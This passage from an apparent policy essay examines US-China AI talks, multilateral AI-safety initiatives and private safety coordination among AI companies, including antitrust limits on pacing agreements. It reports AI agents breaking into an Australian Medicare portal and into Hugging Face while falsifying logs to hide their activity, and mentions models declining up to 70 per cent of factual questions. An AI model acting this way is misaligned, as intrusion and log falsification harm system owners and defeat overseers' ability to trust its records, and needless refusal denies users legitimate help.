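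Excluded parties' power to block an agreement and the compensation they receive, taken together, better explain whether it lasts. Turkey, the Pentagon, West Germany and France could have obstructed an agreement, and each got something it valued before it had to cooperate. Those agreements took effect and lasted for some years at least. Congress and opponents of the Oslo accords could also obstruct, but they got nothing and undid much of what the negotiators had promised. Excluded parties with little power, such as Japan, had to accept the result whether or not they received anything.

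Agreements also did well when they required only one quick act. German troops in Italy laid down their arms within days, and nobody was likely to put the Jupiter missiles back once they were removed. Britain's promised atomic partnership and the Israeli withdrawals did less well, and both needed years of cooperation from people who had not agreed to them. The ABM Treaty is an exception, but it mostly required governments not to build missile defenses.

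The pattern for compensation rests on six cases, two of which failed. If an irrelevant factor were missing from exactly two of the six, the chance that those two would be the failures is 1 in 15, or about 7 per cent. A researcher who tried five unrelated factors of this kind would have about a 29 per cent chance of finding at least one that matched the failures exactly.

Sorting the cases also takes judgement. If the American withdrawal of 2018 counts as a failure of the Oman channel, the pattern has an exception. Ukraine does not fit neatly either, because it won large changes to the text, which Russia then refused to accept. Probably no payment would have satisfied Hamas. "Lasting" also means different things for a surrender that was complete in a week, a freeze designed for five years and a treaty with no end date.

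## Do these lessons apply to talks between the United States and China on AI?

The United States and China have held official talks about the risks of AI, on and off, since 2024. Both governments announce the meetings but say little about what happens in them. By late November 2026 they had agreed on a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the United States, a rule about human control of military operations. No other government took part, even though some supply the chips that AI runs on and an American company's AI agent had already broken into an Australian government website.

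### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, a senior Chinese foreign ministry official, chaired it with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. It ended with "very limited consensus" and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame mismatched delegations. They say the conversation drifted towards trade because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political officials. That contrast may be too sharp, because China's science and industry ministries also took part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Still, Beijing seems to have seen the dialogue as a way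 to steady the whole relationship, while Washington seems to have seen it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither made his restraint conditional on the other's. The two governments had negotiated only when and how to announce their positions. They then held no official AI dialogue for the rest of Biden's term or the first sixteen months of Trump's.

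At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. China now wanted technical discussions rather than political ones, Quartz reported. The main meeting took four months to arrange. Meanwhile, officials talked alongside G20 meetings, and both governments signed a general statement called the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

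On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led talks in New York that covered a possible channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit later that week. Each government then published its own summary (both are quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House summary used "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese summary used "AI" and "in November". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, although the Chinese summary does not use it. In 1971 Washington and Moscow published the same words about missiles but interpreted them differently. The AI summaries differ in the wording itself, though so far the difference is harmless.

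The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). Bessent went further in a television interview the next day, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first rule covers every small targeting decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains either rule.

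Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would restrict or when negotiations would take place (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The next obvious occasion to say more would be the G20 summit, which Trump is due to host in Florida in mid-December.

### How secret are these talks?

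The United States and China both acknowledge their talks on AI, so the talks are not a back channel in the strict sense. They are closer to what Troitskiy calls semi-secret diplomacy. Other governments can therefore lobby before each round, and no ally has to learn of the talks from television, as Satō learned of the opening to China. The lessons of Oslo and the Oman channel apply only weakly, because those talks were themselves hidden.

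The cases about hidden terms are more useful. NATO governments knew in 1973 that Washington and Moscow were negotiating on many issues, but most saw the agreement on nuclear war too late to change it. An unwritten understanding about military AI doesn't even give allies a text to read. South Korea or Japan might have to fight alongside American forces under a rule they know only from a television interview.

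Allies may also fear that Washington will trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, largely at American urging. If Washington relaxed its own controls in exchange for Chinese restraint on AI, Dutch and Japanese companies would have lost business for a policy that Washington then traded away. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against any such exchange, and the evidence so far suggests that Washington is not making one. The Commerce Department tightened China's remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, and Trump said afterwards that he wanted to sell only "older chips". But his cabinet is divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of chip sales and Bessent more hawkish. Like C in the earlier illustration, an ally that cannot see the terms has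 to guess how likely a side deal is.

### The incident channel and the hotline

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline was actually a teleprinter, because written messages are harder to mishear or mistranslate in a crisis. The new channel has at least as much in common with a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents.

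| | Hotline, 1963 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Signed memorandum with technical annex | Signed agreement | A sentence in each government's summary |
| When to use it | Any emergency, as the leaders judge | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
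| Duty to report | None | Immediate | None announced |

The hotline needed no definition of an emergency because the two leaders decided when to send a message. Washington and Moscow took another eight years to agree on a duty to report accidents. France and Britain later made their own accident agreements with Moscow, in 1976 and 1977, so excluded allies can make parallel agreements without joining the original one.

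Another problem with a message about an AI accident is that the recipient may not believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so in Farrell and Gibbons's terms the message alone is cheap talk. It becomes more credible if the sender adds something an attacker would want to withhold, such as the agents' logs or a way to shut the agents down. Sharing these could expose how a company's systems work, so officials would have to decide beforehand what they were willing to share.

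The government sending a warning may also not know what happened, because companies may not have told it. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

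Triolo thinks such a channel could stay useful when tension is high. The record of other links between the two countries is mixed. Their naval and air forces have discussed dangerous encounters since 1998 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Those meetings stopped in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). In February 2023, after an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The military talks have since recovered. The two forces met in Shanghai the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)).

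### What the other governments did

On 21 September, the day after the New York talks, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three requests:

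- Companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Call asks for a role for everyone else, which the American–Chinese talks do not offer, but it does not mention those talks. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the usual reason for wanting such a role, that the risks cross borders (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call, but it binds nobody and does not define its thresholds (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*,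 2026).

Neither the United States nor China signed. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). India's absence matters most for the argument over exclusion. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the rules bound other states far more than the powers that drafted them. It could raise the same objection to AI rules written by the United States and China, but it has not signed this alternative either.

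Three of the governments left out joined a second effort. President Emmanuel Macron gathered leaders and AI executives in Paris and by video on 9 November. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists Britain, France and Japan among nine signatory governments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts only six and omits Britain and Japan. Bessent took part in the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

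The Paris text is more practical than the Call. Its signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, where they are not sensitive, and recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents. Several American companies signed, so the declaration covers some developers whose government stayed out. But it has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which would bring the subject to a forum that includes the United States, China and India.

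*Middle power AI agency*, a Brookings article (2026), makes the general case for such efforts. It argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some choice over the technology they use. So far, they have acted together only loosely. Only five governments signed both the Call and the Paris text, and Germany, Singapore and Australia signed only the first. The two powers also draw them into rival groups. China has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries in the chip and AI supply chain.

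### Who should take part?

One view is that the two powers should keep the talks narrow and bilateral. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on the maritime talks. It would define risks and incidents, share information about them, set notification procedures, and review each incident afterwards. They argue that American–Chinese dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is small and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks, however, broke down for twenty months over Taiwan, a subject outside their scope.

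Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in each government's agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. She faults Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for never publishing its own agenda. She also asks both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The American chip rules of 16 November went against that advice, but the Shenzhen meeting still took place.

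MacCarthy and Schonander would start with the United States and China and perhaps admit other countries later. They want officials with technical knowledge to compare tests and safeguards without bargaining. The two sides would act in parallel, each for its own reasons, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Over time the talks could grow into a network of regulators from many countries, but it would make no rules. Newcomers would gain less from these talks than West Germany and its partners gained from the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those countries could demand changes because the treaty needed their signatures, whereas the United States and China can exchange testing methods without anyone else's agreement.

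Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has argued for going further, with safety agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this treats the dialogue too much like arms control. McGuire has since said that September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

Stubb and Støre take the multilateral position and want UN members to look into an institution now, not after the two powers have finished. This would give smaller countries a say while the rules are still open, but it would be slow. A UN body might need the agreement of governments that want quite different things from it, and standards that Washington and Beijing ignored would not reach most of the leading developers.

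It is harder to name someone who opposes any talks at all. McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, still favours a safety dialogue. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, comes closest, though he criticises the idea of a worldwide agreement, not bilateral talks. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating such an agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He would rather see Europe and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison terms or fines in the billions for those responsible. But governments can enforce their own laws and still hold talks, and a European court has little power over a developer that does no business in Europe.

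### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

In 1968 two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. American and Chinese companies now build most of the leading AI systems, so an agreement on the most advanced ones could sensibly begin with their two governments. The small number of capable actors favours exclusive talks for now, but that may change soon. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to matching the best American models. If developers in other countries catch up in the same way, a two-power agreement will have the same weakness as the 1963 test ban, which France and China ignored.

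Other countries could already obstruct an agreement that limited computing power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. The United States and China would need such suppliers to help track where chips go and to refuse sales to anyone the two governments wanted to hold back. That is a reason to include the suppliers in an agreement, but their inclusion depends on the forum. China sits with Taiwan in APEC, the Asia-Pacific group that met in Shenzhen, but keeps it out of UN bodies, so an institution created by UN members would probably leave out the most important supplier. Taiwan has reason to worry about being left out, because Xi raised its status with Trump at the same meeting where they discussed AI.

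Developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have a different kind of blocking power because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Suppose that each developer able to build a certain dangerous model has an independent 90 per cent chance of withholding it. The chance that all of them withhold it is 81 per cent with two developers but only 35 per cent with ten. One defector could do more damage here than one did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a new nuclear state does not give its bomb to everyone else. An agreement that restricts what developers may release therefore needs to include every country with a capable developer, while a simple exchange of information does not.

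The clearest argument for including third countries is that AI incidents can affect them. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning to Australia about the agent in its health data portal. The response to Chernobyl is a better nuclear precedent for this than the hotline. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing until monitors in Sweden detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify any country that a reactor accident might affect, directly or through the IAEA. Notification remained voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments could similarly keep AI incidents involving military systems in a private channel and report the rest to whoever is at risk.

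The United States and China would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Triolo sees an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Warnings based on Triolo's trigger would come earlier but might be so frequent that officials stopped paying attention. Warnings based on Chan's would be rare but would come after the damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, but the affected country may be unable to tell which has occurred for some time.

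Two governments can agree on a threshold faster than twenty can, so the lack of a definition mildly favours two-party talks for urgent messages, but it favours including more countries for routine reports. If Washington and Beijing use one classification and the Paris signatories another, a company whose agents cause trouble in five countries may have to describe the same event two ways, and researchers will struggle to count incidents.

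Missile agreements were hard to verify, and AI agreements would be harder. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but they cannot show what is running inside a data centre, and no outsider can see whether a human approved a strike. Khrushchev could learn that the Jupiters had left Turkey, but Xi has no comparable way to check the promise that Bessent described. In Verdier's model, poorer inspection requires heavier penalties. With the figures used earlier, the smallest penalty that deters cheating rises to 56 if inspectors miss nine violations in ten, and neither power could easily impose a penalty that severe on the other.

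MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange avoids the difficulty because it contains no promises to check, so the United States and China could conduct it alone. There would be more reason to include others in an agreement that limited AI, because each rival would suspect the other's inspectors of spying on its companies, and smaller countries would want more than the two powers' word that both were complying. An international body could hire inspectors whom both might tolerate, much as the IAEA came to check Euratom's work. But Washington and Beijing would have to let those inspectors into their data centres, which neither has offered to do.

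## Could AI companies make private safety arrangements, and whom would they leave out?

Rival AI companies already test each other's models and warn each other about security flaws. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had also spent several weeks discussing safety with its competitors Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies announce most of these arrangements but keep much of the content private. Smaller developers, foreign governments and people affected by accidents usually have no part in them. If the companies agreed to slow AI development together, they might break competition law.

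### What the companies already share

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more errors. Outsiders had no say in the tests, but they could read about the problems each company had found in the other's models.

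Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from attackers and worrying new capabilities. The public knows these categories but sees little of what the members tell each other.

The meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023 were closer to secret diplomacy. The *Financial Times* revealed in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. A private mediation organisation, the Shaikh Group, arranged the talks, and American, British and Chinese officials knew of them. Google DeepMind stayed away but was briefed, and the big Chinese technology companies did not attend.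 Although the talks were unofficial (Track 2), their ideas were taken up in discussions around a UN Security Council meeting and Britain's AI summit that year. Other governments may have debated those ideas without knowing where they came from.

| Arrangement | What outsiders knew at the time | What they could read later |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva meetings, 2023 | Three governments knew, the public did not | A newspaper account |
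| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | The members and the subjects | Little of what members exchanged |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | Little until publication | Both companies' findings |
| Talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2026 | That they were happening, after some weeks | No joint text by mid-September |

### Proposals to slow down

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face moved the discussion from testing models to the speed of building them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to pace their work so that society had time to prepare, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller proposal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

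- Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same that day, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three companies had been talking since July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body, so the private talks began before Amodei's public appeal. Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that nobody had said whether the talks covered a joint pause.

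Since October, Anthropic has slowed down on its own. It still released two new models and listed its shares in early November, but Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that it then postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It also bars, for 14 days, any new model that advances the state of the art from helping to research its successors, except on safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a pause of 60 to 90 days. He fears a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. Google released four of its most advanced models between mid-October and 18 November.

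Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators have started work. But Mowshowitz says in a December critique, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

### Why they want privacy

If one company discovers a trick that makes several models ignore their safeguards, publishing it before the others have a fix would help attackers. Companies also guard their training methods, which an evaluator could reveal to a competitor. Engineers may describe failures more frankly if nobody will use their words in a lawsuit. American pilots, for example, have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly.

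These reasons justify keeping information from different people. Attackers should not learn of a flaw until it is fixed, but the owner of the affected computer has to know about it to fix it. Trade secrets are a reason to require confidentiality from evaluators, but a much weaker reason to exclude them. Secrecy meant to encourage candour is harder to limit, because the people most entitled to hear about a failure may be the ones who would sue over it.

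Companies cannot be sure that confidential reports will stay confidential. On 30 September, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the FTC plans to demand testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit evaluator that had examined several incidents. Investigators may need that evidence, but companies will probably tell an evaluator less if it might have to hand over its notes.

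### The developers outside

Cohere attended the Geneva meetings in 2023 but not the three-company talks of 2026. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected that calls for stricter safety could let the leading developers stay ahead by writing the rules for everyone else (reported in InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026)). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic wanted to slow a race it was winning.

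The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives their suspicion some support. Six companies signed this voluntary one-page document with President Trump on 29 September. Under it, each company should monitor its models, set up an internal verification team, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible. AI Central argues that the signatories already did all this, so a law based on the accord would cost them little and their smaller competitors a lot. Lawmakers could avoid much of that cost by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on advanced AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a law that exempted small firms would not help if one of them released a dangerous model that anyone could copy.

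Outside developers would lose if the leading AI companies' private terms became law. But if the leading companies only slowed down, outsiders would have more time to catch up, and they could refuse to join without breaking any promise.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

The Medicare case shows what can happen when a developer alone decides when to tell a government about an accident, although it involved only one company and no agreement with its rivals. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says that the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. It read some of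 the program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
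| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

For about the first eight weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then waited about four more weeks to tell the server's owner, which left the portal open to anyone else who found the same flaw. OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation first, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even a short warning would have let Services Australia start repairs while the investigation continued.

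The government also lost time, taking nine days after the email arrived to inform the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. By then Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman in person, and Marles later said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

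The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Australia began a forensic investigation and a review of its procedures, and the break-in strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Much like Satō's government in 1971, the government seems to have resented how it found out at least as much as the event itself.

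Existing rules on reporting accidents would not have helped much. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but they report to the EU's AI Office. California's law allows 15 days, but it mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so this incident probably would not have counted. A better rule would require the developer to warn the owner of any system its agent enters without permission, within a few days and through a contact that someone monitors around the clock.

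### What competition law forbids

Customers are excluded too, and four of them have gone to court. *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September, alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint cites no leaked documents. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treats Amodei's remark that some coordination would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Because the lawsuit uses public statements as evidence, executives may say less about what they are discussing.

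Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to show that they conspired. The plaintiffs must therefore show that the public endorsements amounted to a bargain. That may be difficult, because Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not limit what OpenAI builds.

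An explicit pact to slow down would be much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements *per se*, without examining their effects, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. They judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm thinks that courts could treat a joint promise to slow development as illegal *per se*, while joint safety research carries less legal risk if each company still sets its own schedule. Good motives may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they needed a ban on competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe work.

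European law is stricter in its wording but has a clearer exception. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly forbids agreements that "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. But the article also allows an agreement that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The Commission used this exception in 1999 to approve a deal among washing-machine manufacturers to stop making their least efficient models. AI companies could argue that their pact is like the washing-machine deal, but they would need good evidence that the delay made models safer and that separate efforts would not have worked.

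American companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and theft of data by Chinese companies. The proposal had been added to the annual defence bill by mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

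OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the three-company talks need no waiver, and he may be right if they concern only safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials are sceptical of a special exemption but think existing law leaves room for well-designed safety work. The two federal competition agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law, but their statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop products. So Amodei is right that limits on pace would need government support. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for adapting competition policy because fear of prosecution may deter even useful cooperation. Clearer official guidance could remove much of that fear without allowing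 companies to agree on pace.

### If a third company keeps going

Suppose the law allowed two leading companies to pause together, and a third, three months behind, did not join. A six-week pause would halve their lead. If the pause lasted six months, the third company would end up three months ahead, and the pause would no longer cover the most advanced models. Amodei describes the leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause between two of them could not last long.

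The two leaders must also trust each other, and the earlier reasoning about side deals applies here. A company that stops training has idle computing power, and some developers already supply it to rivals, as Google does to Anthropic. In an invented example with leaders A and B and a third company C, B secretly rents its idle computers to C for 5, which helps C catch up.

| What happens | A's gain | B's gain |
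|---|---|---|
| Both pause honestly | 4 in safety − 1 in lost sales = 3 | 3 |
| Both pause, and B rents computers to C | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| No pause | 0 | 0 |

B prefers an honest pause to no pause, but it does better still by cheating. If A expects this, it will refuse, and both will get nothing. B is less tempted than A was in the earlier example, because a faster C also endangers B. B would turn down any rent below 4. If B would lose 4 by being discovered, it no longer gains from cheating once the chance of discovery exceeds one in four. An evaluator who reads B's training records but not its rental contracts might miss the deal.

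Hiding the pause from C might keep C from rushing to exploit it, but secrecy would also make A and B's pact look more like a cartel, and C would learn less about why they were worried. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader sometimes pauses while the follower sprints. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not when it gets fewer chips. This is a good reason to share reports of serious accidents with developers who have not joined, as long as the reports leave out details that would help them reproduce an attack.

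### Evaluators, regulators and a legal limit

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, compares four ways to organise a pause when a model shows dangerous abilities. Developers could stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to stop, let a single auditor test all their models, or be required by law to stop. The auditor has an advantage over direct talks because it can compare companies without passing one company's secrets to another. But accepting its verdict may still count as an agreement between developers under competition law.

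An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. A firm with that much to lose may hesitate to report that its client broke an agreed pause. Paying evaluators from a common fund, or having a regulator choose them, would reduce this problem. Evaluators could also keep a company's methods secret and publish only whether it had kept its promise.

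Companies can also describe a planned arrangement to the US Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. The department publishes its answers, so smaller developers could see at least the outline of the plan. The answer would show that officials had examined the terms, but not whether A and B were following them. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs like those in the *Buist* case, who could still claim triple damages unless Congress changed the law.

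A legal waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes would remove the need for a pact, since each company would be obeying the law. It would cover C if C were American but not if C were Chinese. The AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. Congress could partly meet his objection by making the agency publish its reasons whenever it extended a delay, and by letting companies appeal to a court. Smaller developers could argue over the terms in public hearings before the rule took effect, which they cannot do in a private meeting of their largest competitors.
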